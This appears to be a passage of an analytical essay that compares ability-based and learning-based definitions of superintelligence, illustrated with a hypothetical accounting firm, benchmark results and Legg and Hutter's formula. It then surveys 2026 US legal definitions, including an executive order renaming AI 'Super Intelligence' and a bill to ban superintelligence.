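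Some of the best entries in the foundation's earlier competitions used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights using the few examples in a new puzzle before answering. In 2024 an entry using this technique scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with about 20% for the 2020 winner, which searched through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a fairly small model of four billion weights.

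These scores don't isolate the effect of updating the weights. The 2020 winner used a different method, and Nvidia's team also trained its model on artificial puzzles beforehand. They also don't measure continual learning, because the scores count the puzzles a system solves, and competitions don't retest systems on earlier puzzles to check for forgetting.

A test of continual learning would have to do that, and would also need a frozen copy of the same model as a baseline. Suppose the accounting firm tests three versions of a system on bookkeeping at the start, after a month of bookkeeping, and after a further month spent only on tax law. The scores are invented.

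| Version | Start | After bookkeeping | After tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no notes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Frozen, with notes | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Weights updated in use | 40 | 75 | 55 |

The third version gained the most in the first month, 35 points, but then lost 20 of them. The second version, which had notes, gained only 20 points but kept them all, so it ended up ahead. If the firm had stopped testing after one month, it would have picked the third version. The firm could also delete the second version's notes and test it again. If its score fell back to 40, everything it had learned was in the notes.

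### Is speed of adaptation a clear measure?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on learning offer a clear measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They don't describe a test of it.

ARC-AGI-3 gives them some support because it measures how quickly a system adapts. In ARC Prize's test with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This is a real margin over people in learning, which few other tests can show. But ARC Prize had to choose the games, the baseline and the unit of measurement, and the result applies only to short games with fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

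Choosing the tasks is as much of a problem when measuring learning as when measuring performance. Goldfeder and colleagues call testing skills one by one "a Sisyphean endeavor" because the possible skills are endless. The skills a system might have to learn are endless too, so examiners still need a sample, along with evidence that fast learning on the sample predicts fast learning elsewhere. Chollet listed the lack of such evidence as a weakness of his original test. Judging usefulness by economic value would probably produce a different list of tasks than a public vote would, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't choose between such standards.

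It is also unclear what counts as a new task. ARC Prize checks its games for novelty by comparing them with each other. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. For example, if the separate solutions are 600 and 400 lines long, a joint solution of 500 lines or fewer suggests that one of the games isn't new enough. But the comparison doesn't show whether a game is new to a particular model, which may have practised on something similar.

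Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire generic knowledge in advance so that they can adapt quickly later, and their measure rewards any head start from such practice. Chollet's measure counts relevant knowledge as priors and lowers the score. The fast invoice system with 99.8% of a solution would therefore beat the slow one on speed but lose on Chollet's measure. Two researchers who both define superintelligence as superior learning could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, even if they agreed on all the facts.

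A measure of learning speed also needs a unit, such as actions or money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost roughly 27 times as much per game. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. Counting only actions makes sense if experience is scarce, as it is for a surgeon who can't practise on thousands of patients, but less sense if the user is mainly concerned about cost.

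A single figure for speed is also not enough to compare a fast learner that soon stops improving with a slow one that eventually does better. Suppose one system's score rises steadily from 0 to 60 in ten hours and stays there, while another's rises by 0.6 points an hour until it reaches 90 after 150 hours. The first system learns ten times as fast if the required score is 60, but only the second ever reaches 80.

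Chollet's rule of using a fixed level that every system can reach would allow only the first comparison and ignore the slow learner's higher ceiling. Examiners could instead average each system's score over the whole period, but the result would depend on the period's length. The fast learner has the higher average if the period is shorter than 215 hours, and the slow learner does if it is longer. If the best human scores 70, only the slow learner ever exceeds people at the task, as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires, even though the other system learns much faster.

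## Whether either kind of superintelligence brings the other

A system can perform far above people, learn far better than people, do both, or do neither. The accounting firm's Expert and Novice are imaginary, but real systems have shown all four combinations within a single domain.

| Ability | Learning | Imagined system, across most domains | Real system, within one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | The Expert | Deep Blue at chess |
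| Low | Strong | The Novice on its first day | AlphaGo Zero at the start of its training |
| High | Strong | The Novice some years later | AlphaGo Zero late in its training |
| Low | Weak | An assistant that follows a fixed script | A beginner-level chess program with fixed rules |

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless without a lot of human help. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and ended up far above any human player. It learned in little time but needed many more games than any person could play.

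The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a similar distinction in people, between fluid intelligence, a flexible general ability to deal with problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence. As Legg and Hutter note, most standard intelligence tests consist of one-off problems and don't measure learning directly. Someone who learns very well but had little schooling can therefore get a low score.

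High ability and the capacity to learn from new data don't guarantee each other at any given time. But a system that learns well may eventually become highly able, and a highly able system may have to learn from new data to stay that way.

### A learner overtakes an expert

In a hypothetical test, the best human scores 100. System A starts at 90 and gains 0.01 points an hour. System B starts at 20 and gains 1 point an hour until it reaches its limit of 120. A's initial lead of 70 points shrinks by 0.99 points an hour, so B catches up after about 70.7 hours.

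| Hours | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 20 |
| 71 | 90.7 | 91 |
| 80 | 90.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 91 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 120 | 120 |

B overtakes A after about 71 hours and passes the best human after 80 hours, while A needs 1,000 hours to reach 100. If A has no limit of its own, it catches up with B after 3,000 hours, or 125 days, and then takes the lead again.

B's fast learning makes it superhuman only because its limit is above 100. With a limit of 95, it would still learn 100 times as fast as A but would never beat the best human. The example also covers just one task, while superintelligence in the ability sense requires a large lead in virtually all domains.

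Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that the answer depends on the time scale. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience rather than intelligence. Solving it eventually may not take much intelligence either, because trying a vast number of possible solutions might be enough. They therefore identify intelligence with adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard, B is more intelligent than A from the first hour, even though B scores 20 then and A scores 90.

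### From learning to ability

The argument that a superior learner would become superhumanly able at everything comes from Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the interview in which Sutskever described his superintelligent 15-year-old. It has four steps:

1. The system can learn any job that a person can learn.
2. Copies of the system can learn different jobs at the same time.
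3. The copies can merge what they have learned into one model.
4. The merged model can do every job in the economy, which no person can, so it is superintelligent.

Patel thinks this would work even if the system learned only as well as a human and had no recursive self-improvement, because people can't merge their minds. Sutskever called a version of the argument valid, but his "strong intuition" was that things would not go that way, and he expects companies to specialise instead. We can't tell from an intuition which step of the argument fails, so each step needs checking.

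Some jobs offer very little experience to learn from. A central banker may see two or three financial crises in a career, and there are only a limited number of others in the historical record. A better learner would get more out of each crisis, but with so few to study, it would have to rely on what it had learned in other fields. The claim that it can learn any job therefore depends on how well it generalises. Sutskever considers poor generalisation the main weakness of current models.

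In other jobs, experience is plentiful but the results arrive late. If B had to wait a month for the results of each hour's practice, it would need 80 months, or nearly seven years, to pass the best human. Sutskever says he can't say how fast such systems would change the economy, partly because the world is very big and its parts move at different speeds.

Current training methods make late results a bigger problem. In reinforcement learning as Sutskever describes it to Patel, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it proposes a solution. It learns nothing until the solution gets a score, and the training procedure then applies that one score to every action. A value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, would let the model learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something has gone wrong without finishing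 the game.

Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, though he thinks models could learn the same things more slowly without them. But a system needs a way to learn a good value function. For chess, it can play millions of games and see which positions lead to a win. For running a school, it would presumably have to see how many schools turned out.

Many copies save time when they can work separately. B would need 2,000 hours to learn 20 jobs one after another, but 20 copies could each learn one in 100 hours. Within a single job, the gain depends on what limits progress. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute, uses self-driving cars as an example. If developers collect data from *N* cars, they acquire experience *N* times as fast as they would from one, and each car's share of the training cost falls to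 1/*N*.

But a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many copies work on it. Copies also tend to have the same ideas. When Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from a million copies of him, Sutskever predicted diminishing returns, because a research group needs people who think differently. Having the same ideas is a more serious problem for discovering new things than for learning existing jobs, where the copies can all use the same textbook.

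### Merging what the copies learn

A single copy could learn many jobs in turn and never need merging, but it might forget the early ones. Suppose B loses 0.1 points an hour on every job it isn't practising. When it finishes its twentieth job, it will score 120 on that job, 110 on the nineteenth and 100 on the eighteenth, so it will beat the best human at only two of the 20. Regular revision would help, but each job would need one hour of practice in every 11 to offset what B loses in the other ten, so B could keep up at most 11 jobs.

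Copies that each keep to one job avoid this problem, but they form a team of specialists rather than one system. Developers could try to combine the copies by averaging their weights, but the merged model can give wrong answers even when every copy is right, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. For example, a toy model might multiply two weights to get its answer. If one copy has learned the weights 1 and 4 and another has learned 4 and 1, both correctly answer 4. Averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged model answers 6.25.

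A safer method is to pool the copies' experience instead of their weights, and train one model on all of it. Drexler expects this kind of centralised learning to dominate, partly because developers can test the new version before releasing it. Large language models are some evidence that it works across different tasks. In a later update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide services as different as translation and summarising.

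However, language models mostly learn from text that people have already written. Lessons from a million workplaces would be messier, and a merged model would have to learn which firm's rules apply where. It would also need enough capacity for all these lessons. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite resources is a reason to expect some loss from merging, but it doesn't show that a merged model would fall below human level.

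Developers may not need to merge the copies. A program could forward each question to the copy that had learned the relevant job, and users might not notice the difference. This would work less well for a question that needs two kinds of expertise, such as whether a new drug infringes a patent. The copies would have to consult each other, as human experts do. The whole arrangement would count as one superintelligence only if the definition allows a system with many parts, as Bostrom's collective superintelligence does.

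Even if merging works perfectly, a model that can do every job may not do each one far better than people, though Patel assumes in the fourth step that it would. A model that equalled the best human in each of 500 occupations would be much more versatile than any person, but it would fail a definition that requires a large margin over the best human minds in each domain.

Further experience might raise a system's ability from human level to far beyond it, and a doctor who was also an expert chemist and statistician might notice things that other doctors miss. But practice can only help up to a limit. Nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, however much experience they have. In chess, the limit is well above the best human, as today's programs show. It is unclear how far the best human teacher or judge could be surpassed.

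Patel also mentions that the system might become better than people at AI research and use this skill to improve its own learning algorithm. It would then need to master only one occupation, with no merging. But it would still have to wait for experiments, and Sutskever notes that good ideas can go unproven for years if nobody has the computing power to test them. The improvements could also shrink from one generation to the next, as in Chalmers's case of diminishing returns.

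### From ability to learning

There is also an argument in the other direction, that ability far beyond human includes the capacity to learn. A superintelligence in this sense outperforms people in virtually all cognitive domains, and learning new skills is one of them, so it must outperform people at learning too. Chojecki's AAI-5 gates make this inference unnecessary by requiring self-improvement separately, but most definitions don't.

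This version of the argument is weak because "virtually all" allows exceptions, and learning could be one of them. A stronger version treats learning as part of most domains. A barrister has to master the facts of each new case, a manager has to get to know the staff, and a scientist has to take account of yesterday's results. A system that couldn't learn in these ways would fall short in all three fields, and in too many others to meet the threshold.

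How much learning these jobs require depends on how long the test lasts. In a one-hour test, a frozen model can read the case file and use it through in-context learning. But if its input can hold a million words and the job produces 10,000 relevant words a day, the input will be full after 100 days, and the model will have to discard or condense something. The same frozen model could therefore pass a test of day-long tasks and fail a test of year-long tasks in the same domains.

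A defender of frozen models can reply that a model with broad enough training would have little left to learn. People need to learn on the job largely because they start out knowing so little. If a model already knew every published case, every common accounting system and most of what there is to know about managing people, it might handle a new job better on its first day than a person would after a year. Bostrom's definition allows for this.

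The reply works best at the moment of release. Afterwards, legislatures pass new laws, companies release new software and researchers open up new fields. Suppose a definition requires a system to greatly exceed people in 95 of 100 domains, and a model does so in 98 at release. If it loses its lead in two domains a year, it will be down to 94 after two years and no longer count as superintelligent, even though its abilities haven't declined. A definition could allow for this by specifying a date, or by requiring the system to maintain its lead for a given period.

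The developers could also restore the model's lead by retraining it every year. Customers would then always have a superintelligence by the ability standard, though the version they used would never learn anything lasting from them. By Javed's holiday test, the retraining would count as the system's own learning only if it was automatic.

A frozen model could meet the ability threshold, at least for a while, if the tasks were short enough or the model broad enough. The longer the tasks and the faster the world changes, the more meeting the threshold depends on learning, whether the model learns on its own or people retrain it.

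### Competence without learning

Drexler argues most directly for separating the two properties. He observes that people call a child intelligent for their capacity to learn, but an expert intelligent for their competence. The difference is easy to overlook because people learn and perform with the same brain. He asks readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The scientist could still solve difficult problems, and we would still consider the scientist intelligent.

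A frozen model can act without learning, which would be a rare disorder in a person. Even a model trained by reinforcement learning no longer needs rewards once it is in use. Drexler's update adds that language models also show the reverse, since they learn a great deal from text without acting. For example, a model can learn from medical textbooks without treating a patient.

Drexler claims that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate" learning with competence. But by his own account, Good and Bostrom define it by adult competence, which leaves learning out rather than conflating it with competence. The confusion comes afterwards, when readers assume that anything so competent must also be learning all the time, as a person would. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he had contrasted "general learning" with "universal competence", which are close to the learning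 and ability senses.

He also suggests a way for a frozen system to provide learning. He argues that in computing, the ability to learn is a capability like any other, and that developing a new skill means building a system that has it. The system that does the building doesn't have to change. If the accounting firm needed help with a new tax, the Expert could design a training course, use it to train a separate model, and give the firm the resulting tax specialist.

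This makes the conclusion of the argument from ability to learning more modest and easier to defend. A system that outperformed people in virtually all domains would probably outperform them at AI research, and could then build good learners if anyone knew enough to do so. Superintelligence in the ability sense would then lead to superintelligence in the learning sense, but only after some work and in a different system, while the Expert itself would keep repeating its five mistakes.

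### One formula for both

Legg and Hutter take the opposite approach and combine performance and learning in a single score. They define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Their formula is:

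*Υ* = sum over all environments of [2^(−*K*) × *V*]

*Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.

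The formula appears to measure only performance, because *V* counts rewards however the agent obtains them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that it emphasises ability over adaptability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also describes it as a measure of performance in decision making.

But nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. Now suppose each coin lands heads 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in another. An agent that always guesses two is right 81% of the time in the first environment and 1% in the second, an average of 41%. An agent that watches the coins and adjusts its guess can get close to 81% in both.

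A fixed habit can, by luck, do as well as learning in any one environment, but not across many different ones. An agent with a high score must therefore be good at learning what kind of environment it is in. The formula measures learning through its effect on performance, so both readings are defensible.

Universal intelligence gives so much weight to simple environments that a simple learning agent can score higher than an excellent specialist. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed. It usually repeats the action that has worked best, but 10% of the time it tries a random one. They conclude that this agent has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but can't exploit even trivial patterns outside it.

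Any such score also has to rank fast starters against slow learners that end up doing better. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit for every environment, so they cap the total reward instead and let each environment determine when rewards are available. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did in the previous round, and the possible reward halves each time. About 99.9% of the possible reward is available in the first ten rounds, so an agent that worked out the rule only after that would gain almost nothing from it. Other environments offer more of their reward later, which favours agents that learn slowly but do better in the end.

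In the formula, every agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action. The rule doesn't have to change, so an agent with frozen weights could score very highly if it could use its whole history, as ideal in-context learning would allow. The Expert would do badly because it starts each day without the previous day's history, not because its weights are frozen.

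Even a perfect score for universal intelligence doesn't guarantee high ability at a particular job at a particular time. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI starts with no knowledge of accountancy, so on its first day at the firm it might well do worse than the Expert.

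No one can build AIXI because no program can calculate *K* in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure itself as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get ever closer to the answer but never finish. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure *K*, though Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines.

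A more basic objection is to the reason for giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter justify this preference by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. If this objection is right, the formula needs different weights, which could reverse the ranking of a given performer and a given learner.

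A practical test would also have to limit what the agent can learn. Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent through many sample environments, perhaps starting with the shortest programs, and note that testers would then have to reset it between environments so that it couldn't cheat by learning the order. This test would measure how quickly the agent adapts within each environment but would miss its ability to retain what it learns from one to the next, the ability the accounting firm wants from the Novice.

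### Maximal adaptivity and maximal generality

Others define superintelligence as having both properties. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, says that people commonly treat maximal adaptivity and maximal generality as part of what superintelligence is. He calls a system maximally adaptive if it can change every part of itself, including the parts that evaluate changes and the parts that model the system itself, and maximally general if it ranges over many policies, copies and self-models at once instead of having a single configuration.

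Perrier's references only partly support this claim. He cites Good, Vinge and Chalmers, among others, for adaptivity, and two of his own papers, Legg and Hutter, and an earlier book by Hutter for generality. No work appears in both lists. Good and Chalmers also treat self-improvement as a consequence of great intelligence, not as part of its definition. Perrier's two conditions are stronger than either the ability sense or the learning sense, so they can't show that one brings the other.

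They do raise a question about what "one system" means after enough learning. Perrier represents changes to a system as mathematical operations and asks whether their order matters. Suppose a system has two parts, with values 3 and 5. One operation marks the difference between the parts by multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 2. An update that doubles the first part and triples the second gives 6 and 30 whether it comes before or after the marking. But an update that swaps the parts gives 10 and 3 if it comes after the marking and 5 and 6 if it comes before.

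In Perrier's terms, the swap doesn't preserve the distinction between the parts. He proves that this kind of disturbance carries over to any self-description the system builds from those distinctions, except in special cases where the effects cancel. If a system can change everything about itself, it may contain nothing fixed that makes the later version the same system as the earlier one. Ordinary software avoids this problem because its developers keep records of each version.

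But a superior learner doesn't need to be maximally adaptive. Turing's child machine, for example, could learn while its basic rules stayed the same. If the fixed part is enough to identify the system, Perrier would call this weak self-modification, and his problem doesn't arise. The Novice could then become as able as the Expert and go on learning, and it would still clearly be the system the firm had bought.

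## What the word means in law and government

A statute's definition of superintelligence can determine who needs government approval and who risks prison. Members of Congress have proposed several legal definitions of artificial superintelligence. The US executive branch has begun to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including programs that neither Bostrom nor Sutskever would call superintelligent.

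### Executive Order 14434

President Donald Trump announced the new name in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. According to the full text printed by the Hindustan Times, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, though it is unclear what that involves in practice.

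The order changes very little for most companies for now, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order doesn't amend any statute, impose obligations on private parties or carry penalties.

The order also keeps the old meaning. "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies and systems that count as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems use input from machines and people to perceive their environments, automatically analyze those perceptions to form models, and use the models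 to formulate options.

This definition sets no minimum level of ability and doesn't require a system to learn. A spam filter predicts which messages are junk, and its decisions change what appears in an inbox, which is a virtual environment. The filter therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" under the official US definition, even if it wrongly blocks one message in ten.

### Learning in other legal definitions of AI

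The order could have used a different federal definition. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 counts a system as AI if it fits any one of several descriptions. The first covers systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience and improve with data. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, uses almost the same wording and includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets".

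Because of the word "or", a system can qualify by learning but doesn't have to. A frozen model can qualify by working without much oversight, or under another item on the list, which covers systems designed to think or act like a human and mentions neural networks. The 2019 definition would have covered every learner, however slow or narrow, along with many systems that don't learn, so it would not have given "Super Intelligence" the learning sense either.

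The European Union's AI Act mentions learning more directly, since its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital explains adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system change while in use. But the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the Act also covers models that do not learn after deployment.

### The arguments over the name

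The order's first section argues that current technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years ago. It says frontier systems go well beyond imitating or automating parts of human intelligence, amplifying human ingenuity and letting Americans do things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other domain. White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the change, saying the government should use a name that "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology", according to the celebrity-news site RadarOnline (*Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

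Trump gave a simpler reason at the United Nations, where he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He has a point, since "artificial" can mean either "made by people" or "not genuine", and a diagnosis made by a machine can still be correct. But this only justifies dropping "artificial", not replacing it with "super".

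The order's argument for "super" applies only to the most advanced systems, but its definition covers all AI systems. The argument also describes what people can do with AI's help, which is different from what AI can do better than people. Microscopes let scientists and doctors do things that were previously impossible, but people don't call them superintelligent.

The Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. These views may well explain the timing, but a name chosen for its appeal could still be accurate.

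Critics mainly object that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, infers from Trump's remarks that he did not know that meaning.

Trump's speech to the United Nations shows why this could matter. He said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The next day Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, warned that it could kill countless people and complained that the President wanted to encourage it. If Trump meant AI in general, Casar was objecting to something Trump hadn't said. A supporter of the new name could reply that words often acquire new meanings, and that the order gives a precise legal definition. This is a good defence of the order, but people listening to a speech can't check the definition as they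 listen.

### What followed the order

The order gave the President's science and technology adviser 60 days to send him proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence". The definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the first section. In the proposal, the adviser also has to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing definition of AI, and suggest matching changes to other statutes.

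The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. No proposal seems to have become public by the start of December, but the adviser may have sent one privately. Arnold & Porter note that the order leaves open whether anyone will publish the proposal.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and doing so could affect which products fall under existing AI laws. For example, a law might require audits of all artificial intelligence that banks use. If Congress replaced that term with "Super Intelligence" and defined it to cover only frontier systems, a simple program that scores loan applications would no longer need an audit.

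Trump's public comments have gone further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October, according to RadarOnline, he complained that the *Wall Street Journal* still used the old name, and promised to ban it in "all relevant documents, and everything else".

On 28 November he criticised the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for the same reason. He added that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

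Trump didn't specify who would have to use the term, or where. The SEC regulates financial markets and what listed companies tell investors, so it might try to require the term in company filings, but it has no obvious power over what journalists say on television. A binding SEC rule normally requires a published proposal and a public comment period, so the President's post could not make the term mandatory by itself.

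The new name has spread quickly within the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was updating its communications. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

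There is less evidence that companies have adopted the term. On the day Trump signed the order, the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Signing the accord doesn't commit a company to using the new name for its own products, and the accord's subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", doesn't include it. Safe Superintelligence and Meta were using the word before the order, so their use of it isn't evidence of adoption.

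### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 as S. 5493. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

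The first condition uses the ability sense of the word but is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition or the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. "Exceeds" doesn't require a particular margin, and "most domains" presumably means more than half. The earlier hypothetical system that beat the best expert in 17 of 20 domains would meet this condition, although it failed a test that required 95% coverage. So would a system that was slightly ahead in 11 domains and very poor in the other nine.

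The condition also doesn't specify which humans to compare AI with. If "human" means an average adult, some current models might already qualify, because they know far more law, medicine and chemistry than most people do. The sponsors probably don't intend this. They would only pause the development of advanced AI, so they seem to regard it as less than superintelligence.

The second condition doesn't mention domains. A program that could only design viruses would qualify if one of those viruses could wipe out humanity. Bostrom's definition would exclude this program as too narrow, but there is good reason for a ban to include it, because a narrow program can still be dangerous.

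In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, Sanders and Casar use a broader definition, which includes systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. A machine that merely equalled people in eight of 20 domains might qualify, though it wouldn't meet the first condition in the press release. The difference could be serious for developers, since penalties under the bill include up to 20 years in prison.

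The phrase about easy modification could even cover the accounting firm's Novice on its first day, because Novice would learn to match people at one job after another if its owner simply put it to work. If letting a system learn counts as modifying it, the ban could apply to a superior learner before it was good at anything, even though the definition doesn't mention learning.

The bill also has a separate category for advanced AI systems, based on the amount of computing used to train them. The House version generally sets the threshold at 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this total in about eleven and a half days. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

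Development of these advanced systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already released.

### Does running a learning system modify it?

A company could presumably keep offering a frozen model it had released before the pause, because answering questions doesn't change the model's weights. The case of a system that learns in use is less clear. Suppose a company trained such a system with 2 × 10^25 operations and released it. An accountant corrects its treatment of leases, and the system updates its weights so that it won't repeat the mistake. Whether that update breaks the law depends on what "modify" means.

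On one reading, modifying a system means deliberately changing it. The developer would modify the system by retraining it, but the accountant would only be using it. This reading fits the rest of the prohibition, since training and fine-tuning are also deliberate. But it would leave a large loophole. A developer could put the system to work in a simulated office for a year, improve it as much as a new round of training would, and call this ordinary use.

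On a stricter reading, any lasting change to the weights is a modification, whoever or whatever causes it. The company would then have to stop the system from learning or withdraw it. But turning off its learning would also change the system, so the law would need an exception to let the company comply.

The stricter reading also treats similar systems differently. A frozen model with stored notes could learn the same rule about leases without any change to its weights. Congress could close this gap by counting the notes as part of the system, but then an ordinary chatbot would count as modified every time it saved a user's preference, such as a vegetarian diet. A pause on AI development is presumably not meant to prohibit that.

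The EU's AI Act has a partial solution. When a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the changes don't count as a "substantial modification" if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the system's initial assessment. A provider could specify, for example, that a bookkeeping program will learn each client's rules from corrections. This works well when a system has a narrow range of things to learn. It would be harder to apply to the Novice, whose main attraction is that it can learn jobs its provider never thought of.

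Learning in use also complicates the computing threshold. Suppose training took 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the limit, and the system uses another 10^22 a day to learn while in use. If those operations count as training, the system would reach 10^25 after 100 days of use and become an advanced AI system.

### Other bills

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to combining the two technical senses. According to its entry in the AGORA database, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), artificial superintelligence must have, or be easily modified to have, every characteristic on a list. The list includes operating autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, and matching or exceeding human performance across most domains or tasks, including those related to learning.

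The accounting firm's Expert might therefore not count as superintelligent under S. 2938. A system that forgets each day's work would struggle to run an open-ended project for months. Its owner might get around this by adding stored notes, and a court would then have to decide whether that was an easy modification.

S. 2938 also separates superintelligence from "advanced" AI, but its threshold for advanced AI is more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. That is ten times the figure in the House ban bill. The Senate bill would not ban superintelligence immediately. Its text on Congress.wiki refers to options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, potentially including nationalisation.

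Congress has not settled the boundary between superintelligence and AGI either. According to BillTrack50's summary, a 2025 Senate defence bill defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. S. 2938 uses almost the same performance standard for superintelligence, so a machine could qualify as AGI under the defence bill and come close to qualifying as superintelligence under S. 2938.

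Lawmakers can also regulate self-improvement without defining superintelligence. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers would still have to define self-improvement, which may be no easier, but nobody would have to compare a machine with humans in every field.

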